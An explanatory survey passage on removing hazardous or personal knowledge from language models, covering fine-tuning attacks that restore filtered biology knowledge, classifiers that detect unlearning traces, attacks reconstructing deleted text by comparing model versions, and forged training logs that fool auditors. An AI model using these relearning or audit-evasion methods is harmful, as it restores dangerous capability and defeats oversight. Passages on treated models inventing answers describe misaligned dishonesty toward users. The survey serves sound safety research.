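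The researchers also found that always choosing the longest answer to the WMDP biology questions gives a score of 46%, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. They showed no apparent overall loss on tests of other subjects, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

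To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats unchanged, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text.

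Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers. When given the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well on these questions, but models treated with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two defences protected against more types of attack than either did alone, but no defence withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. A filtered model is close to a reference model, so a model that matched the reference perfectly would also be able to use information supplied in the prompt.

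### Doubts about filtering

*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run of the fine-tuning attack would cost about 50 dollars in computing time if a suitable dataset were already available. Durability also depends on the learning rate, and *Deep Ignorance* reports attacks at a single, fairly low rate. When Rosati and colleagues compared ten defences, the *Deep Ignorance* model lasted longest at the highest rate, but its defence still failed after 126 steps.

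Data may therefore account for most of the expense. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The researchers add that nobody understands well how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its dataset.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in a setting where the data is easy to get. They trained protein language models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, and developers usually release them with open weights. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially the larger models, and had little effect on other proteins.

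Further training on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. Recovery was most expensive for a model with three billion parameters, at between 47 and 79 dollars. The cost rose with model size, so the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Larger models also needed more tokens to recover as a proportion of their original training tokens, contrary to what *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found for language models. Both trends are uncertain because they come from one family of models, with one training run per model.

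These costs leave out finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are public, but hazardous knowledge in text may be harder to collect. The measurements also concern predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Even so, the models had never seen the excluded proteins, and adding the missing knowledge was cheap once the data was available. Removing knowledge until a model matched one of these would therefore not have protected anyone for long.

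### Removal that lasts longer than the reference

Some removal can outlast what a match would provide. Glarou and Jaggi trained models from scratch on general web text from which they had filtered medical documents, as a stand-in for hazardous ones. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on some of the removed documents, pushing the model away from predicting them. They then counted how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

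| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Filtering looks far weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted training on hundreds of millions of tokens, but the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a filtered model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* tested when a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats. Medicine is also a broad subject that a model can partly learn from other text. In addition, Glarou and Jaggi used much smaller models, and their attacker used whichever learning rate worked fastest.

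The advantage of suppression also depends on the measure. In longer attacks on the two largest models, the suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one. But a model trained with a finer filter, which removed individual medical words instead of whole documents, did as poorly as the suppressed model by the end.

A strict supporter of indistinguishability would have to reject the suppressed models. Before any attack, the largest one was much worse at medical questions than the filtered model, so outputs alone would distinguish the two. The derivation also implies that if filtering alone provides the reference model, a developer can't have both the match and the extra resistance. A treated model that matched the reference in its weights would relearn about as easily as the reference, and the twentyfold advantage at the largest size would disappear.

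For hazardous knowledge, the extra resistance is more valuable, provided that it does not harm the model's other abilities too much. At the largest model size, suppression harmed performance on biology questions only slightly more than filtering alone did. But its durability is still modest in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. The experiments used medicine as a proxy, with one pretraining run per model and models of at most about a billion parameters, so they do not show that a developer could get the same advantage for weapons-related knowledge in a frontier model.

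## When visible traces of removal help an attacker

A model that is unusually ignorant of one subject, like Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models, has a trace, a detectable sign that a developer applied a removal method. Supporters of indistinguishability see this as a weakness because it may show an attacker where to look. How much the trace helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to build a weapon gains little from learning that a company removed virology from its model, but someone investigating a particular person may gain a great deal from learning that the company removed information about that person.

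### How visible the traces are

Chen and colleagues applied RMU and NPO to four open-weight chat models, using WMDP as the target, and tested whether classifiers could recognise the treated versions. They put 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions to the original and treated versions of each model, then trained the classifiers to identify which version had written each response. They tested the classifiers on 355 new questions from each benchmark and on general chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset. One classifier read the response text, and another read the activations in the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into token scores.

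The table shows how often the text classifier was right, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | RMU, hazard questions | RMU, unrelated exam questions | RMU, chat prompts | NPO, unrelated exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 79% | 68% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | 65% | 99.7% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% | 98.9% |

RMU was almost undetectable in Zephyr-7B on prompts unrelated to the removed subjects, but in Yi-34B, the largest of the four models, it was obvious even from answers to ordinary exam questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that removal is easier to detect in larger models. However, on unrelated prompts it was slightly harder to detect in Qwen2.5-14B than in the smaller Llama model, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

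NPO was easy to detect partly because it damaged the models. It cut Yi-34B's MMLU score from 72% to 42%, while RMU cut it only to 71%. The NPO version also answered a harmless public health question with a string of meaningless placeholder tokens, which any user would notice. Damage on this scale doesn't explain everything, because Qwen2.5-14B lost only about five points on MMLU after NPO and the classifier still recognised it almost every time.

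The classifier that read activations was right at least 98% of the time for both methods, on every model and every type of prompt. This held even for Zephyr-7B's answers to unrelated exam questions, where the text showed almost no sign of removal. RMU shifts the activations in the layers it alters, and the effect carries through to the last layer, where a small neural network can learn to recognise it. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore find a trace that a user with query access would miss.

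A user with query access can still do better than the table suggests, because the table's figures are for single responses. If a classifier's errors on different questions were independent, a majority vote over 25 responses would raise its accuracy from 79% to more than 99%. Real errors are probably not independent, but an attacker who collects many responses should still expect to beat the single-response figure. A developer also can't easily hide the trace by rewording the model's answers. When Chen and colleagues had another model paraphrase responses from the RMU version of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

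### What an attacker needs to build a detector

The classifier learns from labelled examples, so an attacker needs responses from at least one model known to have undergone removal and from its original. The classifier's accuracy depends on the choice of examples. Classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained only on answers to hazard questions were right 52% to 61% of the time when detecting RMU from answers to unrelated exam questions.

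An attacker could apply RMU to a downloaded model to produce training examples, then use the resulting classifier on a different model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on Zephyr-7B, Qwen2.5-14B or Yi-34B were right between 75% and 99% of the time on the other models. (The paper's text gives 82% as the lowest figure, but its results include two of about 75%.) The classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B was right between 49% and 58% of the time on the others, which is close to guessing.

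These transfer tests used activations, so they don't show whether a detector would transfer to a model that an attacker can only query. They also used the same removal method and target throughout, whereas a real attacker may know neither. The classifier only had to choose between an original model and a treated one. Developers fine-tune models for many other reasons, and the results don't show how often the classifier would mistake ordinary fine-tuning for removal.

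### Whether detection guides attackers

Chen and colleagues argue that in the open-weight setting, traces of removal can "drastically shrink the adversary's search space". An attacker who knows which models have had knowledge removed can focus on those instead of attacking every candidate. Chen and colleagues support this claim by argument alone, because their experiments measured only whether removal can be detected.

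Visible traces of removal most plausibly help an attacker when several models all fail to answer hazardous questions. Some of the models may never have learned the subject, while others may still hold the knowledge in suppressed form. Restoring suppressed knowledge is usually quicker than teaching it from scratch, so an attacker who could tell the models apart would waste less effort.

But an attacker who wants hazardous knowledge will ask about the hazard, and a model treated with RMU tends to answer those questions with gibberish. Chen and colleagues focused on unrelated questions because an attacker may not know what the developer removed. That assumption is fair when the target is a private record, but someone trying to make a biological weapon already knows which subject to ask about. The removal in Zephyr-7B is nearly undetectable on unrelated questions, but this would give its developer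 little protection against such an attacker.

Developers have reasons to announce that they have removed hazardous knowledge, and often they would have done so. Anyone who reads the announcement would not need a classifier to detect the removal.

A trace can also prompt an attacker to switch from the treated model to an untreated one of similar ability, if one is available for download. Concealing the trace would then help by wasting the attacker's time on the treated model, but the knowledge would remain available elsewhere. Durable removal has the same limit, since it protects only the model the developer applies it to.

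### How much work concealment adds

An invented example helps compare the value of concealment with that of durability. Suppose an attacker has 20 candidate models that all fail hazardous questions, but only one holds the knowledge in suppressed form. The attacker can screen a model in one hour, perhaps by training it briefly to see whether the knowledge starts to return. Fully recovering the knowledge from the right model then takes 10 hours.

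| What the developer does | Time to find the model | Time to recover the knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a visible trace, with weak removal | 0 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Conceals the trace, with weak removal | up to 20 hours | 10 hours | up to 30 hours |
| Leaves a visible trace, with durable removal | 0 hours | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

Concealment adds at most 20 hours to the attacker's work, while durable removal adds 9,990. The most that concealment can add is the number of candidate models multiplied by the time needed to screen each one. For concealment to match durable removal in this example, screening would have to take about 500 hours per model, or the attacker would have to screen nearly 10,000 models.

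A supporter of concealment could object that screening may not stay quick. If removal is fairly durable, an hour of training might produce no visible progress in any of the 20 models. An attacker who couldn't see the trace might then spend 10,000 hours training each of 19 wrong models before reaching the right one, so concealment would add as many as 190,000 hours to the attack.

This objection depends on the treated model still being an easier target than the other 19. If removal had left it no easier to teach than the others, finding a trace would not help an attacker. Concealment therefore helps most when removal is strong but incomplete. Its benefit also depends on attackers not sharing what they find, because one public report identifying the treated model would end the search for everyone.

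### When the fact of deletion is harmful

For personal data, the presence of a record can be as revealing as its contents. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model for choosing drug doses for a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's clinical records helped to train the model also learns that the patient has the disease. Deleting the records doesn't protect the patient if the deletion is visible, because an observer can infer that the records were in the training data.

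An attacker may be able to identify the patient from the treated model alone, because removal methods often push membership inference scores too low, as Brimhall and colleagues found. Suppose someone tests 100 patients and finds ordinary scores for 99 and an unnaturally low score for one. That patient probably asked for deletion. Matching the reference model would prevent this, whereas durable removal might not. For example, a model that produced gibberish whenever it saw a patient's name would reveal none of the file's contents but would still show that the file had existed.

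A deletion does not always need to be completely secret. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, distinguish between hiding that a deletion took place and hiding which record it affected. They compare the second aim to a redacted document, where readers can see that something is missing but not what it was. A company with millions of users could safely reveal that it had deleted somebody's data, but the same admission from a clinic with five patients would make that person much easier to identify.

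### Comparing the old version with the new one

Someone who has access to a model both before and after a deletion can look for what changed. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a model that somehow reveals the sum of its training data. If the total of all patients' bills is 84,200 euros before one patient's deletion and 81,700 afterwards, that patient's bill was 2,500 euros. The attack works because the deletion is perfect, meaning the second total is exactly what it would have been if the patient had never been included.

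Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on classifiers. Their attacker already had a copy of a record and wanted to know whether the developer had deleted it. The attacker queried both versions of the model with the record and looked at how the probabilities had changed. To learn what a deletion looks like, the attacker also trained similar models on other data and deleted records from those.

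The researchers scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training data, where 0.5 is chance. On a decision tree that had not memorised its training data, ordinary membership inference on the original model scored about 0.5, while comparing the two versions scored 0.89. In 85% of cases, the comparison made the attacker more confident about the record than ordinary membership inference did. Requesting deletion therefore made it easier to identify a person whose presence in the data had been well hidden.

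The attack failed when the model returned only its predicted label, but it still worked when the model also returned that label's probability. It also failed when the developer used differential privacy.

Other attacks recover the contents of a deleted record. Gao and colleagues could extract a deleted sentence in full from language models that predict each word from only the one or two words before it. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstruction of records deleted from linear regression models.

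Neural networks are harder to attack in this way. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, tried to reconstruct deleted images from the difference between an image classifier's weights before and after removal. When the developer had used a fast approximate method that edits the existing weights, the main object in the image was recognisable. After exact retraining it generally was not, except when the training set contained only a few images. The randomness of retraining changes the weights in ways unrelated to the deleted image, which hides the difference the attacker is looking for.

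### Extracting text after exact retraining

In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether exact retraining protects deleted text in language models. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on a dataset, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same pretrained models without a tenth of the data. The second set never saw the deleted text during fine-tuning, so they were reference models for that stage of training.

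The attacker in these experiments knows part of each deleted passage, usually the first half, and tries to reproduce the rest. Words that the old version considers much more likely than the new version does probably come from the deleted text. The attacker uses these differences to choose each next word. The table shows the share of passages recovered word for word:

| Deleted text | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
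|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| General biology, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| General biology, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Wu and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 artificial medical records in the format doctors use. They assumed the attacker might know details such as a patient's name and date of birth.

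After exact retraining, an attacker who had only the new version could recover almost nothing. With only the old version, the attacker could recover two-thirds of the medical records recoverable with both. Much of the danger therefore comes from the old copy, which would leak data even if the developer had never released a new one. Comparing the two versions still increased recovery, and more than doubled it for Phi-1.5 on the news and biology text. The increase was smaller when the old model had memorised its training data more thoroughly, because the attacker could then recover more from that model alone.

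Attackers may well have the model from before the removal. People who download open-weight models often keep earlier copies, and someone who attacked a model through an interface may have saved its output probabilities. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) adds that users who request deletion typically have access to the model before and after the deletion.

Wu and colleagues found no effective defence that preserved the model's performance. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted reduced recovery only slightly. Adding enough random noise during training reduced recovery to about what an attacker could recover from the old version alone, but the model then performed barely better on the remaining data than it had before any fine-tuning.

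For hazardous knowledge, this attack adds little risk, because an attacker with the old version can ask it for help. The biology passages in the experiment were also harmless sentences from research papers. The result matters for hazards mainly when an attacker has saved some of the old version's outputs but can no longer query it.

### Harm to people who did not ask for deletion

Deletion can also expose people whose data stays in the model. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with medians. Suppose a service publishes the median age of five people aged 30, 41, 47, 52 and 60, which is 47. The 52-year-old then asks for deletion. If the service reports the lower of the two middle values that remain, the published median becomes 41, which is the age of someone who made no request.

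An exact median is not very private to begin with, so Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result. They construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with strong privacy protection for everyone in the dataset. If the algorithm must behave like perfect retraining after each deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the entire dataset. A definition satisfied by perfect retraining therefore cannot rule out such a leak. The task is artificial, however, and the proof does not show that deletion requests would expose a language model's training data in this way.

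*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) provides experimental evidence of a milder version of the problem. It tested five removal methods on six datasets and found that removal can make the remaining records more vulnerable to membership inference. The attacker compared predictions before and after removal to sort records into deleted, retained and never seen.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard for deletion, under which an attacker who requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original model and the deleted records already revealed. It does not require the new model to resemble one that never saw the deleted data. So even in privacy, indistinguishability from a reference model is not enough when attackers can compare versions of the model.

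### When the list of hazards is secret

Concealment is also valuable when a developer's choice of what to remove is sensitive. Suppose security experts privately warn a company that an obscure technique is more dangerous than the published literature suggests, and the company removes knowledge of it from its model. An attacker who found the gap would learn that experts are worried about this technique, whereas attackers already know that experts are worried about virology.

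Chen and colleagues tested whether a treated model reveals which topics its developer removed. They compared the model's next-token probabilities on prompts about removed topics with those on other prompts, using measures such as the model's uncertainty. Using the NPO version of Zephyr-7B as a guide, they could tell the two kinds of prompt apart more than 70% of the time in other treated models. One of their four measurements compares the treated model with its original, so an attacker would also need access to the original model's predictions.

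Half of the test prompts concerned removed subjects, which makes the test much easier than finding a few removed topics among many. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 topics, of which the developer removed 10, and the detector classifies both removed and unremoved topics correctly 70% of the time. It will flag 7 of the removed topics and 297 of the others, so only about 2% of the flagged topics will have been removed. If the attacker sends 25 prompts on each topic and takes a majority vote, and the errors are independent, the detector will flag about 27 topics, including nearly all 10 that were removed. A weak detector could narrow the search considerably for someone willing to send 25,000 prompts. The attacker must still think of the right topic to test, and an obscure technique may not be among the 1,000.

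Comparing a model before and after removal can reveal the subject more directly. In another experiment by Hu, Wang and colleagues, the attacker could only query the two versions of an image classifier and had to identify which of ten classes the deleted images came from. When the developer deleted a whole class, the attacker identified it for all ten classes after approximate removal and for nine after exact retraining. When the developer deleted only a tenth of a class, about five images, the attacker identified nine classes after approximate removal but only three after retraining. The experiment shows that even exact retraining can reveal what kind of material is missing, although choosing among ten known classes is much easier than finding an unknown hazard.

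Matching the reference model would prevent gibberish and strange probabilities from revealing the removed topic, but it would not hide the gap in the model's knowledge. If a rival company's model can explain the technique and this one can explain only the topics around it, an attacker may still suspect removal. The developer could hide the gap by also removing some harmless neighbouring topics, but this would make the model less useful to legitimate users.

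The table sets out what concealment can protect, depending on the content and on the attacker's access:

| What the developer removed | Attacker can query the treated model | Attacker has the treated model's weights | Attacker has both the old and new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal data** | The fact that the person's record was in the training data | The same fact, though protecting the record's contents also requires durable removal | Very little, because even exact retraining can expose the deleted record |
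| **A publicly known hazard** | At most the time the attacker would spend screening models | At most the screening time, which is short if relearning is cheap to test | Nothing, because the old version still has the knowledge |
| **A secret list of hazards** | Which topics the developer considers dangerous, unless the model's ignorance stands out | The same list, but it is harder to hide because activations carry traces that text may not | Very little, because differences between the versions can point to the removed topics |

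## Whether developers should disclose what was removed

Hiding a removal from attackers also hides it from people with good reasons to know about it. A regulator may want evidence that a developer removed what it promised to. A vaccine researcher may want to know whether a model answers virology questions poorly because the developer deliberately removed that knowledge.

### Why the finished weights prove little

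An auditor who receives only the finished model has to infer its training history from the weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this cannot work in general, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

At each training step, the optimiser takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights and applies the average:

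$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t;\, x_i)$$

Here w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and b for the number of examples in the batch. Only the average gradient affects the weights, so two batches with no examples in common can produce almost the same step. A developer who wants to deny having used a document can therefore search for a substitute batch that omits it but moves the weights in nearly the same way, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

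A training log does not solve the problem, because a developer can forge one. The log records the weights and the batch at every step, and the auditor repeats each step to check that it leads to the recorded weights, within a small error ε because results differ slightly across hardware. A developer who has trained on the document already has a genuine log, and only needs to replace the batches containing the document with others that pass this check. The log then describes training without the document, although the model is unchanged.

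Thudi and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, some datasets let a developer match a training step to within ε using different data, provided the developer can choose the batch size and draw on unlimited data. They also tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the best of many random substitutes came within about 10⁻⁶ of the original step, not counting hardware noise. They conclude that an auditor can verify only the removal procedure, so the developer must use an algorithm with known properties and provide evidence of having run it correctly.

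Later work makes forging look harder in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the results of a training step vary between runs. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor who sets ε at the level of ordinary hardware noise would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, the chance of finding a suitable substitute at random is vanishingly small unless someone has engineered the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known kinds of forging. These results help an auditor who has the training records, but not someone who has only the weights.

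Forging matters less for hazardous knowledge than for a personal record, because many other documents may teach the same fact as the disputed one. The auditor mainly needs to know whether the model still has the knowledge, which a test of the model can address.

Testing the model's answers is not enough, however. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that models can pass such tests while their internal representations still contain information about the removed data, so it argues for audits with access to those representations. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, says that a dishonest provider could alter its logs or fine-tune the model to pass the auditor's checks. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions that compare a treated model with a retrained one "generally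 not auditable", because the retrained model is usually unavailable.

A model trained on filtered data and a model treated with RMU can have similar WMDP scores, but the RMU model relearns the hazardous knowledge far more quickly. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer removed the knowledge, as well as the test results.

### A signal for auditors that users cannot see

A perfect match with the reference model might seem to leave an auditor nothing to find. But a treated model that matches the reference still differs from the original, and an auditor can compare it with the original while most users cannot. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, base a definition of auditability on this difference in access. For a question x and an answer y, they calculate

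$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\left[\log p_0(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_u(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where A is the set of token positions in the answer, p₀ is the original model's probability for each token and p_u is the treated model's. The gap G should be large for removed material and close to zero for everything else. The auditability score is the probability that a random item from the forget set has a larger gap than a random item from the retain set, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

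Their method has two stages, which a provider can add to any removal method. The first, GapWiden, trains the treated model further to raise the gap on the forget set to 6 while keeping it near zero on the retain set. A gap of 6 means the treated model gives a typical token of the removed answer about one four-hundredth of its original probability. This makes the removal obvious to the auditor, but also easier for users to notice.

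The second stage, GapVeil, hides the difference from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the treated model acts only as a detector. If a draft's gap is above a threshold, the system discards the draft, bans the content words it used and has the original model write another. After three more attempts, the system returns the draft with the smallest gap.

Tiwary and colleagues tested this with eleven removal methods. The table gives averages for an eight-billion-parameter model on TOFU, with a tenth of its fictional authors removed, and for a seven-billion-parameter model on MUSE's news articles. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

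| Measure | TOFU, before and after | MUSE news, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | 0.944 → 0.997 | 0.846 → 0.993 |
| Concealment from users | 0.753 → 0.993 | 0.769 → 0.833 |
| Forgetting | 0.904 → 0.927 | 0.575 → 0.887 |
| Retained knowledge | 0.631 → 0.955 | 0.569 → 0.380 |

On MUSE, the system lost knowledge it was meant to retain. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the removed and retained articles, which led the system to reject correct answers to legitimate questions. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology in much the same way, so removing it may cause a similar loss.

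The auditability scores are also somewhat inflated, because Tiwary and colleagues calculated four versions of the gap and reported whichever separated the data best for each method. A high score does not show that removal is durable. RMU on its own scored 0.999 on TOFU, although a little fine-tuning undoes its removal.

For biosecurity, GapVeil's main weakness is that the original model still writes every answer. GapVeil is in effect a filter on a model that retains all its hazardous knowledge, and anyone who stole that model would have that knowledge too. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on keeping the weights confidential. They warn that using it on an open-weight model would carry severe privacy risks, because the widened gap could help someone extract the deleted data. The method suits a company that has to answer deletion requests and serves its model through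 an interface.

### Gibberish, guesses and admissions of ignorance

People who use a model behind GapVeil get a fluent substitute for the removed answer, with no sign that anything is missing. A model that had never learned the subject would also tend to guess. The alternatives to a fluent substitute are incoherent text, which some removal methods produce, and a statement that the model lacks the knowledge or will not provide it.

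An open statement that the knowledge was removed serves a legitimate researcher best, provided it is true. A researcher who gets gibberish loses time but knows to look elsewhere. A fluent guess is more dangerous because nothing marks it as a guess. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at about chance on the stricter version of the WMDP biology test, so they chose the wrong answer about three times in four.

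Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. When asked about Vioxx, a model treated with RMU invented a description of the drug, while one treated with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. Gu and colleagues count both as failures of honesty. They also object to methods that replace a removed fact with a plausible false one, because they consider this more misleading than admitting uncertainty.

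One study measured how often models admit ignorance by asking them WMDP biology questions without the multiple-choice options. Models that declined to answer or expressed uncertainty were asked again.

| Model | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to answer "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
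| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

BLUR is a removal method in the same family as RMU. Gu and colleagues' ReVa uses the same kind of loss as RMU but replaces the random vector with a direction taken from the model's activations when it declines to answer a question. Training on "I don't know" answers produced about as many refusals as ReVa at first, but most disappeared when the researchers repeated the question.

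These are refusal rates, not error rates, since a model that does not decline may be right, wrong or incoherent. The experiment did not include a model that had never seen the material, but the original models' behaviour gives some idea of how one would respond. Zephyr-7B, one of the two models in the study, gets more than a third of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions wrong. If the original models declined only about 2% of the open questions, they probably guessed at many answers they did not know.

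A model can output "I don't know" about material it has retained. One method that trains models to give this answer produced many refusals, but the model still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. An evaluator who counted only the refusals would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Multiple-choice tests can mislead in the other direction. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and models treated with gradient ascent or NPO chose it often, but they did so about as often when the option read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It had learned to avoid the first four positions rather than to express uncertainty.

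ReVa's refusals are steadier, but they do not prove that the knowledge is absent either. The method trains the model to behave as though it were ignorant, whatever its weights still contain, and Gu and colleagues did not study relearning attacks in depth. Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders recovered hazardous knowledge from models treated with RMU, so "I don't know" may be untrue of such a model. A statement that the developer has restricted the subject would be true whether or not the knowledge remains. It would be honest towards users, but evaluators would still need other evidence to determine whether the model has the knowledge.

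Disclosing the removal in the model's answers also makes the model distinguishable from a reference model that would guess. A developer who wants to match the reference model and still be honest could put the notice in the documentation or the interface instead. Users of the interface could then see the notice next to the answer, but people who download open weights may never read the documentation.

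### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about what they remove. In its August 2025 model card for *gpt-oss*, OpenAI states that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and that it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. The card does not give the amount of data removed.

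A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. This detail changes what a reader should expect from the filtering, because a large model may still learn a hazardous fact from half the data. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes its filters more generally, as classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual content involving minors.

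Anthropic has published both a method and a result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful CBRN information, removed it and trained models from scratch on the rest. This cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved their useful abilities. Outsiders can infer from the figure that about two-thirds of the measured capability survived, which they could not learn from a bare announcement. But the post presents the work as an experiment, so it does not show what Anthropic did to the models it sells. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* announces a later project on dangerous knowledge, but that project does not show this either.

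Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such filtering. The article attributes this to competition and worries about copyright, neither of which has to do with keeping dangerous topics from attackers. *Deep Ignorance* reports what share of documents its filters removed, how the classifier worked and how well the models resisted attack, so a developer can disclose much more than OpenAI did.

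European rules call for more disclosure, though mostly to regulators. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to document how they processed and filtered their training data. This documentation is for the authorities and need not be public. Developers of the most capable models also agree to report their safety measures to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The code does not require developers to show that a removal method matches a retrained model.

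### The case against a detailed list

A detailed public list of what was removed could help attackers choose a topic, especially if it included an obscure technique that experts had warned about privately. A long list would also save attackers the work of sorting through the literature, even if every item were already public. Publishing the filter could be worse than publishing the list, since anyone could use the classifier to find hazardous papers.

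A model that discloses which topics were removed creates a similar problem. The attacker in the earlier example needed 25 prompts per topic to narrow the search. If the model were asked about each topic and its answers disclosed any removal, one prompt per topic would be enough. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model give the same notice across a whole field, including its harmless parts. Researchers would see some unnecessary notices but would lose no knowledge as a result.

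Details of the method can help attackers too. Hu and colleagues found relearning much more effective when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered. Evaluators would benefit from the same information, because a test that does not target that layer may make removal look stronger than it is.

These arguments support withholding the details from the public, but they do not justify hiding the fact that knowledge was removed or its general subject. Anyone planning an attack with a known pathogen will discover the gap by asking a few questions, while a student or a doctor may not realise it exists.

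### Public categories and confidential details

A developer could publish the broad categories of knowledge it removed, the kind of method it used, the effect on legitimate uses, and the results of attempts to recover the knowledge. It could give auditors, but not the public, the forget set or the filter's rules, the share of data removed, the training records, and the weights before and after removal.

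WMDP's makers kept some of its sensitive questions as a private test. An auditor could also use private questions, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass. Li and colleagues proposed supervised access to an unrestricted model, and researchers who need the removed knowledge could apply for it.

*TrustErase* (2026) describes a more formal arrangement, in which an independent authority does the initial training and distributes secret "passports" that providers use when they run the model. Users who have requested a removal can then verify that the model they receive reflects it. Frontier developers are unlikely to let an outside body train their models, so their auditors would probably have to rely on records and on their own tests. Those records could be forged or selective, as Thudi and colleagues describe, so the auditors would need the power to rerun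 parts of the training.

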